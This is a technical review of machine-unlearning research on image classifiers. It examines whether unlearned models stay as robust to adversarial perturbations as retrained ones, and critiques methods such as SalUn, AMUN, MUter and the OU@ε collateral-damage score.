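The three methods with the smallest gaps under PGD do no further training. Logit masking doesn't change the weights, and dampening and DAMP each edit them once. Among the methods that do train, SalUn, which keeps half the weights fixed, has a smaller gap than random relabelling, which doesn't. The new final layer has a larger gap than either, and its learning rate, 0.0005, was five times theirs. This order fits the idea that extra training lowers robustness whether or not the model has anything to forget, but it comes from one run of each method.

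Replacing the final layer gives the result most similar to the puzzling fine-tuning result in the truck experiment. Neither method uses wrong labels, yet both leave the model less robust than retraining does. Lower clean accuracy accounts for only about 1.3 points of the 7.0-point loss in robustness here, since CNN-5 averaged 89.4% on unaltered images after its final layer was replaced and 90.7% after retraining. The rest might come from the extra training or from the replaced layer, but the table's results are not enough to separate the two effects.

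### Gradient ascent's collapse

Gradient ascent's 20.0% probably reflects a model that could no longer classify unaltered images well either. Hatami and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the attacked models, but they report that gradient ascent on CNN-5 averaged 81.6% clean accuracy over five runs, each forgetting a different CIFAR-10 class. In a separate experiment that removed classes one after another, its clean accuracy fell to 43.5% after the first class, airplanes.

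The explanation for the 46.2-point robustness gap depends on which of these figures applies to the attacked model. If its clean accuracy was 81.6%, lower clean accuracy accounts for 9 points of the gap and extra damage from the attack for 37. If it was 43.5%, lower clean accuracy accounts for 45.7 points and extra damage for 0.5.

The FGSM result fits a clean accuracy of 43.5% for the gradient ascent model better than 81.6%. FGSM lowered the retrained model's accuracy by about 10 points, and the other unlearned models probably lost a similar amount. The gradient ascent model would have lost 57 points if it started at 81.6%, but 18 if it started at 43.5%. The 81.6% average might also include a collapsed run, since one run at 43.5% and four at 91.1% would produce it. Even with a starting accuracy of 43.5%, the collapsed model would be somewhat more fragile than the retrained one, keeping 46%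 of its clean accuracy under PGD compared with 74%.

The loss function shows how such a collapse can happen. This version of gradient ascent also uses the retain set, and minimises

(loss on the retain set) − 0.1 · (loss on the forget set).

The loss on an image is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right label, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose both losses start at 0.1, so the total is 0.09. If the forget loss rises to 50 and the retain loss to 2, the total falls to 2 − 5 = −3. By this measure the model has improved, although it now gives the right label of a typical retained image a probability of about 14%.

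Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, found the same instability when they unlearned sets of individual CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-9. They used gradient ascent, either alone or alternating with ordinary training on the retain set, and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either hardly changed the original model or badly damaged it. With a forget set of just ten random images, some runs came close to retraining, but an operator would have had to know the right learning rate and stopping point in advance. They also prove, for a simplified form of logistic regression, that when forgotten and retained examples are correlated, combining ascent with descent can move the model directly away from the retrained solution, which is worse than doing nothing. The gap of 46.2 points therefore depends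 heavily on the settings, and another learning rate might have given a gap close to zero and a model that had forgotten little.

### Why logit masking nearly matches retraining

Logit masking has the smallest gap from retraining under PGD, even though it removes nothing from the network. Its features for the forgotten class are identical to the original model's, and anyone with access to the weights can remove the mask.

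The mask slightly raises accuracy on retained images because it eliminates one wrong answer. If an attack has pushed a photograph of a deer into the forgotten class, the masked model gives its second choice, which may be "deer". On a fixed set of altered images, a mask cannot make a correct answer for a retained class wrong, since the correct label already had the highest score. The masked model labelled 100 more of the 9,000 images correctly than the original did under FGSM, and 110 more under PGD. The PGD gain accounts for 1.2 of the 2.2 points between the original and retrained models, so more than half of that difference does not come from the weights.

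The last point is the difference between a network trained on ten classes and one trained on nine, and it is small enough to be chance. On the retained classes, the original network was already about as robust as the retrained one. A method could therefore get a small robustness gap without changing the weights at all, so a small gap is weak evidence of forgetting.

Earlier results on unaltered images are consistent with this. In *Machine Unlearning: Linear Filtration for Logit-based Classifiers*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) used a baseline that removes the forgotten class's output unit, which has the same effect as a mask. They trained 100 small convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10 and another 100 on CIFAR-10 without airplanes, then removed the airplane unit from the first 100. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart by their scores. The best classifier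 was right about 80% of the time on airplane images but only about 56% of the time on images of the other classes, barely better than guessing. The adversarial accuracies in the comparison table also cover only images of retained classes, where masked and retrained models are hardest to tell apart.

Baumhauer and colleagues also define weak unlearning, which requires only that the model's outputs have the same distribution as a retrained model's. Cutting off a class's unit failed this test for the airplane class and left the information about the class largely intact. When they reconstructed a typical picture of a person from the weights of a face-recognition network, cutting off that person's unit barely changed the picture.

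Hatami and colleagues show that a smaller change to the output has a similar effect. The final layer of CNN-5 adds a constant, the bias, to each class's score. Lowering the bias for frogs by 5.5 reduced accuracy on frogs to 19%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 90%. A mask is equivalent to lowering the bias by an infinite amount. Their tests suggest that several unlearning methods rely partly on bias shifts, whereas DAMP does not change the biases.

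### SalUn in the two experiments

SalUn's gap was 40 points on Tran and Woo's ResNet50 and 2.7 points here. The two experiments differ in nearly every setting.

| | Tran and Woo | Hatami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet50 | Probably CNN-5 |
| Original training | 400 epochs of Adam at a fixed rate of 0.0001 | 50 epochs of SGD at a rate falling from 0.1 |
| SalUn | 50 epochs of SGD at 0.0001 | 10 epochs of Adam at 0.0001 |
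| Random relabelling | 50 epochs of Adam at 0.0001 | 10 epochs of Adam at 0.0001 |
| Points lost by the retrained model | 40 under FGSM | About 10 under FGSM, 24 under PGD |
| SalUn's gap (points) | 40 | 0.0 under FGSM, 2.7 under PGD |
| Random relabelling's gap (points) | 30 | 0.1 under FGSM, 4.3 under PGD |

The type of attack cannot explain the disagreement, because both teams used FGSM, and adding PGD widened SalUn's gap only slightly. The budget might explain part of it, since Tran and Woo's attack did more damage to the retrained model and so may also have exposed larger differences. But the budget alone is unlikely to explain all of it, because PGD here did more than half as much damage to the retrained model as their FGSM did, yet the gap it produced was less than a tenth as large.

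Random relabelling gives the clearest evidence on the optimiser and learning rate, because both teams used Adam at 0.0001. The gaps were 30 and 4.3 points, so these settings alone don't destroy robustness. They might still do so over 50 epochs instead of 10, but neither team tested this by attacking models after different amounts of unlearning. For SalUn, the optimiser changed along with everything else, so its effect can't be isolated.

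The two studies' results may also differ because Tran and Woo never lowered the learning rate when training their original model. Hatami and colleagues report that their original model was nearly as robust as the retrained one, so their unlearning methods started close to the retrained model's robustness. Tran and Woo's methods may have started much further from it.

Tuning probably matters as well. Hatami and colleagues tuned all the methods for certain data sets and networks, aiming for high accuracy on retained classes and low accuracy on forgotten ones. The SalUn model they attacked had probably lost almost no clean accuracy, while Tran and Woo's was 10 points below retraining.

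The choice of network could matter just as much. On Hatami and colleagues' ResNet-18, SalUn averaged 64.0% clean accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes, 22 points below retraining, although the stated settings were the same as for CNN-5. On their ViT, SalUn was more than 5 points above retraining. Tran and Woo's SalUn models also fell further below retraining on the ResNet than on the ViT. If the attack table had covered the ResNet-18, SalUn would probably have looked almost as bad as it did in the truck experiment.

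However, a residual network alone does not cause the problem. Random relabelling on the same ResNet-18 kept 86.3% clean accuracy, slightly more than retraining, though it uses the same kind of wrong labels as SalUn and lets every weight change. On Tran and Woo's ResNet50, random relabelling lost 14 points. Attacking the ResNet-18 models at several budgets would show whether SalUn's low clean accuracy on that network comes with the extra fragility Tran and Woo found, or whether the network only makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

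## Whether a more robust starting model keeps its advantage

Most of the unlearned models in Hatami and colleagues' comparison ended up about as robust as the model they came from. An operator might therefore hope to limit the damage by making the classifier more robust before any deletion request arrives. Testing this requires the adversarial accuracy of a robust starting model and an ordinary one, each measured before and after the same unlearning. If the robust model leads by 20 points before unlearning and by 15 afterwards, it has kept three quarters of its advantage. Several teams have applied unlearning to networks that were, or should have been, unusually robust, but none reports all four figures.

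### Unlearning from grokked networks

Grokking is a delayed jump in test accuracy. A network fits its training data but does poorly on new examples for a long time, then starts to classify them well as training on the same data continues. Researchers first described it in 2022 in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock. Humayun and colleagues observed a similar late rise in accuracy under PGD, which they call delayed robustness.

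Liang and Li (2025) asked in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* whether such networks also unlearn better. They trained a ResNet-18 and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and saved each one twice, once at the best point before the jump and once after it, typically around step 500,000 (almost 1,300 passes through the training data in batches of 128 images). They chose two classes, put 15% or 50% of those classes' images in the forget set, and applied the same unlearning methods with the same settings to both versions.

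They attacked the ResNets after unlearning with two of these methods, gradient ascent and ∇τ. The second alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The table gives accuracy on attacked test images.

| Budget ε | Gradient ascent, grokked (%) | Gradient ascent, early-stopped (%) | ∇τ, grokked (%) | ∇τ, early-stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
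| 0.10 | 19.0 | 12.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.15 | 18.4 | 11.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 | 18.1 | 11.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Liang and Li conclude that grokked models keep their robustness advantage through unlearning. But they did not attack either network before unlearning, so they don't know whether there was an advantage to begin with, or how large it was. They assume one based on the work of Humayun and colleagues, who found that batch normalisation prevented or delayed the late gain in robustness. Liang and Li used the standard ResNet-18, which includes batch normalisation. They also did not attack a retrained model, so the robustness gap between unlearned and retrained models can't be calculated from their figures.

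It is unclear which attack Liang and Li used. They write that it was PGD, but their formula and table label are for FGSM. The budgets are also very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 changes each value by about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, and ε = 0.20 by 51. The usual budget is 8 steps. Ordinary networks have little accuracy left at these budgets, so differences between them are hard to see.

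After unlearning with ∇τ, the grokked ResNet was only half a percentage point more accurate than the early-stopped one under attack at ε = 0.05. With 15% of the two classes in the forget set, its clean test accuracy was also higher, at 76.0% compared with 68.9%. Both networks kept about 5.5% of their correct labels under attack.

The interpretation of the gradient ascent result depends on the size of the forget set, which Liang and Li don't give for this test. If it was 15%, clean accuracy was 80.4% for the grokked network and 69.7% for the early-stopped one. The attack then lowered accuracy by 60 and 55 points, so the networks kept 25% and 21% of their correct labels, which would be a small advantage for the grokked network. If it was 50%, gradient ascent had already ruined both networks, leaving clean accuracies of 16.0% and 12.4%, close to the 10% that a network would score by giving every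 image the same label. The figures under attack would then mostly reflect how much gradient ascent had damaged each network. One would expect a network that has nearly stopped responding to the image to lose little accuracy when the attack budget quadruples.

The grokked ResNet kept its lead in clean accuracy. It started 7 points ahead, at 80.7% against 73.7% for the early-stopped network, and with the smaller forget set it finished 7 to 11 points ahead after gradient ascent, ∇τ, SCRUB and Fisher unlearning. After fine-tuning it was 38 points ahead, but only because the early-stopped network's accuracy had fallen to 32%, which suggests that the shared settings didn't suit that network.

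Even so, the early-stopped network is a weak baseline. It labelled only 79% of the retained training images correctly, whereas a network about to grok should already fit its training data. The ordinary ResNet-18s that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny trained reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10 test images, far above both of Liang and Li's networks. Liang and Li's experiment therefore compares two rather inaccurate networks, and an operator with a well-trained one can't infer much from it.

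### Whether delayed robustness is real

Two papers from November 2026 disagree about the premise. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced the late rise in accuracy under PGD attacks in several setups, but showed that stronger attacks still fooled the networks. They attribute the apparent gain to two side effects of training for too long.

One problem is softmax collapse, in which the right class's score is so far above the others that the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, even if a small change to the image would flip the label. The other problem comes from the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps by the size of recent gradients, so it keeps taking large steps after the gradients have become tiny. When van den Beemt and colleagues corrected both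 problems, they found no delayed robustness.

Liang and Li trained with SGD, so the Adam problem doesn't apply to them, but softmax collapse might. If the loss gradient for an image is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged at every budget, so the grokked network's prediction would stay the same. This is another possible reason why the network's accuracy fell only from 20.1% to 18.1%.

By contrast, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports delayed robustness in a simple network trained on handwritten digits and in two language models. It tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes some designed for cases where PGD fails. The attack budget for the digits was 0.03, about a tenth of the usual size for that data set. Neither result settles what happens in a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but after van den Beemt and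 colleagues' work, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that long training alone makes such a network robust.

Grokking would be an unreliable way to prepare for deletion requests. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), only 7 of 15 simple networks with depths of two, four or eight grokked within 400,000 steps, and none of the five with a depth of four did. Because grokking took five to six times as much training, Liang and Li describe it as a way to study which properties help unlearning.

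### Gradients that overlap less

Liang and Li attribute the better clean accuracy to a grokked network handling the forget and retain images more separately. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on each set and compared the two gradients. For a ResNet trained on SVHN, the cosine similarity between them was 0.999 before grokking and 0.426 after, which correspond to angles of about 3 and 65 degrees.

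By these figures, if the two gradients are equally long, a small unlearning step that raises the forget loss by 0.1 also raises the retain loss by about 0.1 in the early-stopped network, but by only 0.043 in the grokked one.

Liang and Li also offer a simple model of why the overlap falls. They assume that an image uses each of the network's modules with probability p, and derive an expected similarity of pρ, where ρ is the similarity of two images' gradients within a module they share. If ρ is near 1, a value of 0.426 means that each image uses a little under half of the modules. But p and ρ can't be separated from this one measurement, because the result would be the same if every image used every module and ρ were 0.426.

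Liang and Li also report exactly the same pair, 0.999 and 0.426, for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Two data sets are very unlikely to agree to three decimals, so one pair is probably a copying error. But the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 shows the same tendency, falling from 0.990 before grokking to 0.521 after.

None of this predicts adversarial accuracy, because the overlap describes what happens when the weights change, and an attack changes the pixels. Their measurements of local complexity are more relevant. Local complexity counts how many of the network's linear pieces meet near an image, and in Humayun and colleagues' work, robustness to PGD appeared as this number fell late in training. Around CIFAR-10 test images, it rose after unlearning from 29.4 to 34.8 in the early-stopped ResNet and from 6.9 to 14.9 in the grokked one. The grokked network still had lower local complexity,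 but the difference had shrunk from about fourfold to a little over twofold. If local complexity tracks robustness at all, unlearning reduced the grokked network's advantage.

### Forgetting with adversarial examples

Networks that somebody has deliberately made robust are a better test, since their advantage doesn't depend on the dispute about grokking. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Not All Wrong is Bad*, unlearned from two kinds of them with a method called AMUN (adversarial machine unlearning). They designed it for sample unlearning, and it works as follows:

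1. For each forget image, run 50 steps of PGD with a very small budget, measured as the overall length of the change.
2. If the model's label hasn't changed, double the budget and try again, until it does.
3. Keep the altered image together with the wrong label that the model gives it.
4. Fine-tune the model on these altered images and on the original forget images with their correct labels, adding the retain set if it is available.

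Boundary Shrink also takes wrong labels from an attack, but it attaches them to the unaltered images, which contradicts what the model has learned. AMUN attaches each wrong label to the altered image that the model already classifies that way. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 only on these altered images with their wrong labels, it stayed fairly accurate on test images. Random wrong labels, or the same wrong labels on unaltered images, reduced accuracy much more.

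The fine-tuning is meant to lower the model's confidence on the forget images to its level on images it wasn't trained on. Suppose a forget image has an altered copy at a distance of 0.2, and there are only two classes. The margin, which is the right class's score minus the other's, is 2 at the original, giving the right label a probability of 88%, and 0 at the copy. Fine-tuning makes the model more confident in the wrong label at the copy, so the margin there drops to −1. Unless the scores change more steeply between the two images than before, the margin at the original has to drop to 1, and the probability to 73%. Because the copy is so close to the original, the scores on images further away need not change much.

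The same arithmetic suggests that AMUN makes the model less robust. Fine-tuning moves the decision boundary from 0.2 away from the forget image to 0.1, halfway to the copy, so an attack needs only half the change. AMUN in effect reverses adversarial training, because it teaches the network wrong labels for altered images. Its effect may stay local, as its designers intend, but when the forget set is a tenth of the training set, many test images probably have a forgotten image nearby.

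### Smoother networks and TRADES

A theorem in an earlier version of the paper, *AMUN*, gives a reason to expect that robust networks suit the method. Let θ_O, θ_R and θ_U be the weights of the original, retrained and unlearned models. Then

‖θ_U − θ_R‖² ≤ ‖θ_O − θ_R‖² + (2/β)(Kδ − C),

where δ is the distance from the forget image to its altered copy and β limits how sharply the loss curves. C is larger when, among other things, the altered copy also fools the retrained model. K is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The bound guarantees that unlearning brings the weights closer to retraining only if C exceeds Kδ, which is easier when K is small. However, the proof assumes a convex loss, a single forgotten image and a single gradient step, and a ResNet satisfies none of these conditions.

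A Lipschitz-constrained network has a small Lipschitz constant K, which is the most it can stretch a change in its input. If three layers can stretch a change by factors of at most 2, 3 and 1.5, the network can stretch it by at most 9. Limiting each factor to 1 limits the whole network to 1, so small perturbations stay small. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis shows that this works poorly with batch normalisation, because the batch normalisation layers stretch changes more to compensate. In ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, limiting the other layers raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack only from 22.2% to 24.5%. Removing batch normalisation as well raised it to 41.4%, with a clean accuracy of 92.1%. The thesis reports no unconstrained network without batch normalisation, so removing it may account for much of that gain.

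The second kind of robust network was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Its loss is the sum of two terms, one for errors on unaltered images and one for the difference between the model's predictions on an image and on an attacked copy. A weight on the second term sets how much accuracy on unaltered images the developer gives up for robustness.

The next table shows the results of unlearning a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from ResNet-18s. The last column shows how often a membership inference attack rates a random forgotten image as more likely to be from the training data than a random test image. Random guessing would give 50%.

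| Starting network | Model | Clean test accuracy (%) | Forgotten image ranked above test image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Retrained | 94.33 | 50.00 |
| Ordinary | AMUN with retain set | 93.45 | 50.18 |
| Ordinary | AMUN without retain set | 91.67 | 52.24 |
| Lipschitz-constrained | Retrained | 89.01 | 49.95 |
| Lipschitz-constrained | AMUN with retain set | 86.94 | 49.12 |
| Lipschitz-constrained | AMUN without retain set | 87.55 | 49.55 |
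| TRADES | Retrained | 81.72 | 50.04 |
| TRADES | AMUN with retain set | 84.99 | 47.18 |
| TRADES | AMUN without retain set | 79.74 | 54.61 |

Unlearning without the retain set worked at least as well on the constrained networks as on ordinary ones, but the test was easier to pass on the constrained networks. Because smooth networks memorise less, the membership attack distinguished retained images from forgotten ones only 54.1% of the time in the retrained constrained model. The attack might have scored about 54% even on a constrained network that had forgotten nothing.

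All these measurements concern clean images and privacy. Before unlearning, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues confirmed that the constrained networks were more robust than ordinary ones, since over 97% of the altered images had to lie further from the originals. They did not attack any of the networks after unlearning, so their claim that AMUN is effective on robust models refers only to forgetting.

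One result suggests that the TRADES model may have lost robustness. With the retain set, AMUN ended 3.3 points above retraining in clean accuracy. The original model had learned from more images, which could explain some of the gap. But ten epochs of fine-tuning with an ordinary loss could also have raised clean accuracy while removing some of the robustness gained from TRADES. Running PGD on the existing models would show whether robustness fell.

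### An update designed for adversarial training

Liu and colleagues did measure adversarial accuracy after unlearning, and against retraining. Their 2023 method, MUter, is for adversarially trained models, in which removing one image also changes the worst perturbations of all the others. Approximate methods of this family estimate how far the weights should move by dividing the deleted image's gradient by the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The curvature describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and for an attacked image it has two parts:

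total curvature = A − B²/D.

For one weight and one pixel, the total curvature is A − B²/D, where A is the curvature in the weight with the perturbation held fixed, D is the curvature in the perturbation, and B measures how strongly the two interact. D is negative because the attacker has found the perturbation with the highest loss, so the second term adds to A. With A = 2, B = 1 and D = −2, the total is 2.5. The correct step for a deleted image with a gradient of 1 is then 0.4. A method that uses A alone takes a step of 0.5, which is 25% too long. The error has the same sign for every remaining image, so it doesn't average out.

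The formula holds only if the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the budget. Attacks on images usually push many pixels to the limit, and those pixels stay there when the weights change slightly. The indirect effect vanishes for these pixels, so the formula may overcorrect.

Liu and colleagues tested MUter on a Wide ResNet, a wider version of the ResNets described so far. The network had been adversarially trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, and they then trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD at 8/255. They deleted between one image and 8% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Of the seven approximate methods they compared, MUter came closest to retraining in weights, clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy. The other six were designed for ordinary training and leave out the indirect effect. On simpler linear models, all six clearly lost adversarial accuracy as more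 data was deleted, while MUter stayed close to the retrained model. A model can therefore stay robust through approximate unlearning, at least when the update accounts for the attacks and little of the network has to change.

The "retrained" model in the CIFAR-10 test had only its last layer retrained, on top of the same frozen features. Those features came from ImageNet images that nobody had asked to delete, and they probably supplied most of the robustness. Extending MUter to the whole network would be hard because it stores a curvature value for every pair of weights. The last layer has about 6,400 weights, or 41 million pairs, while the full network has about 36 million weights, or more than a quadrillion pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest compressing these values as future work.

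Speed is less of an obstacle for small requests. MUter deleted one CIFAR-10 image in 3.8 seconds and ten in 38, while retraining the last layer took nearly an hour and a half. At that rate, MUter would stop being faster than retraining at around 1,400 images, or 2.8% of the training set. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the weights, which helps to hide any remaining influence of the deleted images. More noise made every method less accurate and less robust.

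No one appears to have repeated the comparison with retraining for a network that was adversarially trained from start to finish. Zhao and colleagues' random-deletion experiment did not include a retrained model.

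## Measuring damage to images near the forgotten class

Most of the accuracies reported so far are averages over all retained test images, which can hide serious damage to a small group. If a CIFAR-10 network forgot one class and then mislabelled the 180 retained test images most similar to it, its average accuracy would fall by at most two points. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) argue that unlearning does most of its harm among such images, and propose a score, OU@ε, to measure it.

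Over-unlearning (OU) means removing more from a model than the operator intended. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) treats it as the goal of an attack. A malicious user alters the images submitted for deletion so that they lie at the decision boundary, and unlearning them moves the boundary a long way. Ha and colleagues look for OU in ordinary class unlearning, with no attacker.

### How OU@ε works

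Write z_k(x; θ) for the score that the original model, with weights θ, gives class k on image x. For a forget image of class c, the margin is

g_c(x; θ) = z_c(x; θ) − (the highest score of any other class).

It is zero at the decision boundary. Ha and colleagues define the region of interest as the set of perturbed forget images

A_ε = { x + δ : x in the forget set, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, |g_c(x + δ; θ)| ≤ β },

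where ε is the perturbation budget and β limits how far from the boundary, in score, an image may end up. They compute OU@ε as follows:

1. Perturb each forget image with three steps of PGD against the original model, using a budget of 0.03.
2. Run the original model on the perturbed image, set the forgotten class's probability to zero, and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. Call the result p.
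3. Run the unlearned model on the same perturbed image, and call its probabilities q.
4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, and average it over all the perturbed images.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions p and q is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from m plus half that of q from m, where m is the average of p and q. It is zero when p and q are identical, and at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

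The calculation needs the two models and the forget set but no retained images, because the perturbed forget images stand in for retained images near the boundary. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they can. Chen, Zhu and colleagues pushed forget images across the boundary and used them in place of the retained data to decide which weight changes were safe. Their unlearned CIFAR-10 network labelled 85.5% of the real retained test images correctly, compared with 83.8% for the original network.

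The following made-up probabilities are from a three-class network that is to forget trucks, for one perturbed photograph of a truck.

| Model | Truck | Automobile | Ship | Divergence from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.216 |
| Original, truck removed and rescaled (p) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Unlearned model A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.007 |
| Unlearned model B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.193 |

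Model A still ranks "automobile" above "ship" for this picture, as the original model does, while model B reverses the order. But the original model, which has forgotten nothing, has an even higher divergence than model B, because half of its probability is still on "truck". A high score can therefore mean either collateral damage or incomplete forgetting. A logit mask produces exactly the probabilities in p, so it always scores zero, although it leaves the weights unchanged.

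### Scores and accuracy on real images

Ha and colleagues removed one randomly chosen class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using nine existing methods and their own, Spotter. To check the score against real photographs, they averaged the feature vectors of the forgotten class and ranked the retained test images by their distance from that average. They then measured clean accuracy on the nearest 2%, 5% and 10%.

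Four of the methods are new here or appear under a new name. Boundary Expand trains a temporary extra class to absorb the forget images and then deletes it. DELETE, the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains the network towards the rescaled probabilities on unaltered forget images. UNSC restricts weight changes to directions that should have little effect on the retained classes. Learn to Unlearn trains the network to misclassify the forget images, with a penalty to protect its other knowledge.

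| Model | OU@ε | All retained (%) | Nearest 10% (%) | Nearest 5% (%) | Nearest 2% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 94.0 | 77.6 | 71.8 | 57.8 |
| Retrained | 0.238 | 94.7 | 84.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Spotter | 0.023 | 94.0 | 80.6 | 78.7 | 77.2 |
| Boundary Expand | 0.096 | 93.5 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 75.6 |
| DELETE | 0.122 | 94.0 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 74.4 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.144 | 87.2 | 66.3 | 60.9 | 54.4 |
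| Random relabelling | 0.156 | 91.4 | 71.3 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| UNSC | 0.158 | 93.9 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| SalUn | 0.166 | 89.1 | 73.2 | 69.3 | 63.9 |
| Fisher unlearning | 0.175 | 87.0 | 65.1 | 60.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.327 | 81.4 | 54.9 | 47.6 | 37.8 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 0.339 | 89.4 | 64.1 | 57.1 | 53.9 |

Random relabelling, SalUn and Learn to Unlearn look fairly sound on average. All three label more than 97% of retained training images correctly, and their accuracy on retained test images is 3 to 6 points below that of retraining. On the 2% nearest the forgotten class, the gap is 17 to 27 points. Gradient ascent, Fisher unlearning and Boundary Shrink also do badly near the forgotten class, but the damage is already partly visible in their average accuracy.

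Ha and colleagues describe these figures as averages over three runs, but the figures probably come from a single run. All 36 accuracies on nearby images correspond to whole numbers of images out of 180, 450 or 900, which would hardly ever happen with averages over three runs. Each accuracy in the last column is based on only 180 images, so it is uncertain by up to about seven points either way, which is too little to explain the largest differences.

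The damage sometimes extends beyond the images nearest the forgotten class. The nearest tenth accounts for about 0.5 of the 0.7 points that separate DELETE from retraining, but only 1.1 of SalUn's 5.6 points. SalUn is still about 5 points below retraining on the other nine tenths. Its loss of robustness in the truck experiment was also too large to come only from images near the forgotten class.

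The original model scores 57.8% on the nearest 2% of images, which is lower than most of the unlearned models. This is probably because it often mistakes these images for the forgotten class, which the unlearned models rarely do. Boundary Expand scores 75.6% even though, according to Ha and colleagues, it changes only the final layer, so most of the 23-point gap between the original and retrained models seems to come from removing one wrong answer. An unlearned model can therefore be more accurate than the original on nearby images even if unlearning damaged its ability to classify them.

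Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found the same kind of local damage in a harder test. They deleted half of the couch images from CIFAR-100 and compared the results, averaged over five runs, with retraining. Influence unlearning scored 71.5% on the whole test set, against 72.1% for retraining, but only 32.0% on test images of couches, against 49.6% for retraining. Gradient ascent labelled 98.6% of the retained training images correctly but only 66.6% of the retained couch images, compared with 99.7% for retraining.

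In linear regression, unlearning by gradient ascent does more damage to examples that resemble the deleted one. Each step of ascent on a deleted example x_f adds a multiple of x_f to the weights, so the prediction for another example x_q changes in proportion to ⟨x_q, x_f⟩, the overlap between their feature vectors. Dolgova and Stich prove that the resulting extra squared error, compared with retraining, grows with the square of this overlap, apart from a term that vanishes as the data set grows. Ignoring that term, an example with an overlap of 0.8 would have 16 times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.2.

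One analysis of random relabelling uses logistic regression with more features than examples. When the model is also trained on the full retain set, it again agrees with a retrained model about the retained training examples, but not about new examples that resemble the forgotten ones. This fits Tran and Woo's randomly relabelled ResNet50, which did much better on the retained training images than on the retained test images.

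### The retrained model's poor score

The retrained model has a worse OU@ε than eight of the ten unlearning methods, yet it is the most accurate model at all three distances. Ha and colleagues argue that its score isn't comparable with the others because its weights weren't derived from the original model's. They also write that "the retrained model is not the normative reference" for their purpose. They want a model that can't recognise the forgotten class or quickly relearn it, but otherwise keeps the original's knowledge.

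That is a reasonable goal for an operator who wants to remove a capability. But OU@ε cannot show whether unlearning did more harm than retraining would have, because it measures distance from an edited version of the original model. If the retrained model learned a different and better boundary between automobiles and ships, the score counts the improvement as damage.

Among the ten unlearning methods, lower scores tend to go with higher accuracy on the nearest 2% of images, with a rank correlation of about −0.77. Although Boundary Shrink scores slightly better than UNSC, it labels 38 fewer of the 180 images correctly.

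It is also uncertain how closely the score depends on the boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss after an image crosses the boundary, so many perturbed images may end up well inside another class unless one discards those outside the β limit. When Ha and colleagues replaced PGD with random noise, which isn't aimed at the boundary, the scores were similar (for SalUn, for example, 0.195 with noise and 0.166 with PGD). They take this as a sign that the score is stable, but it may equally mean that unlearning changes the model's output all around the forget images.

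### Spotter

Spotter, the remedy that Ha and colleagues propose, trains the original model on the forget set alone by minimising

λ₁ · L_unlearn + (1 − λ₁) · L_over + λ₂ · L_sim.

L_unlearn pulls the model's output on each forget image towards the original model's rescaled probabilities, and L_over does the same on perturbed forget images. L_sim is the average cosine similarity between the feature vectors of forget images, so minimising it spreads those vectors apart.

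The scattering protects against a relearning attack that Ha and colleagues also devised. The attacker averages the features of five images from the forgotten class and blends the average into the final layer's weights for that class. After this attack, the SalUn model recognised 95.3% of the forget set, the retrained model 58.7% and the Spotter model 0.2%. The retrained model had never been trained on the class, but its general features were enough to separate these images from the rest.

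Adding Spotter's terms to other methods usually lowered their OU@ε. UNSC's fell from 0.158 to 0.009, and SalUn's fell from 0.166 to 0.035 while its accuracy on retained test images rose from 89.1% to 93.4%. Boundary Shrink's OU@ε rose from 0.144 to 0.223, even though its accuracy improved by more than three points.

Spotter's OU@ε scores are low partly because L_over trains the model on almost exactly what OU@ε measures. Accuracy on real images is a fairer test, and Spotter's advantage there is much smaller. Its OU@ε score is about a seventh of UNSC's, but it correctly labels only three more of the 180 nearest images than UNSC does.

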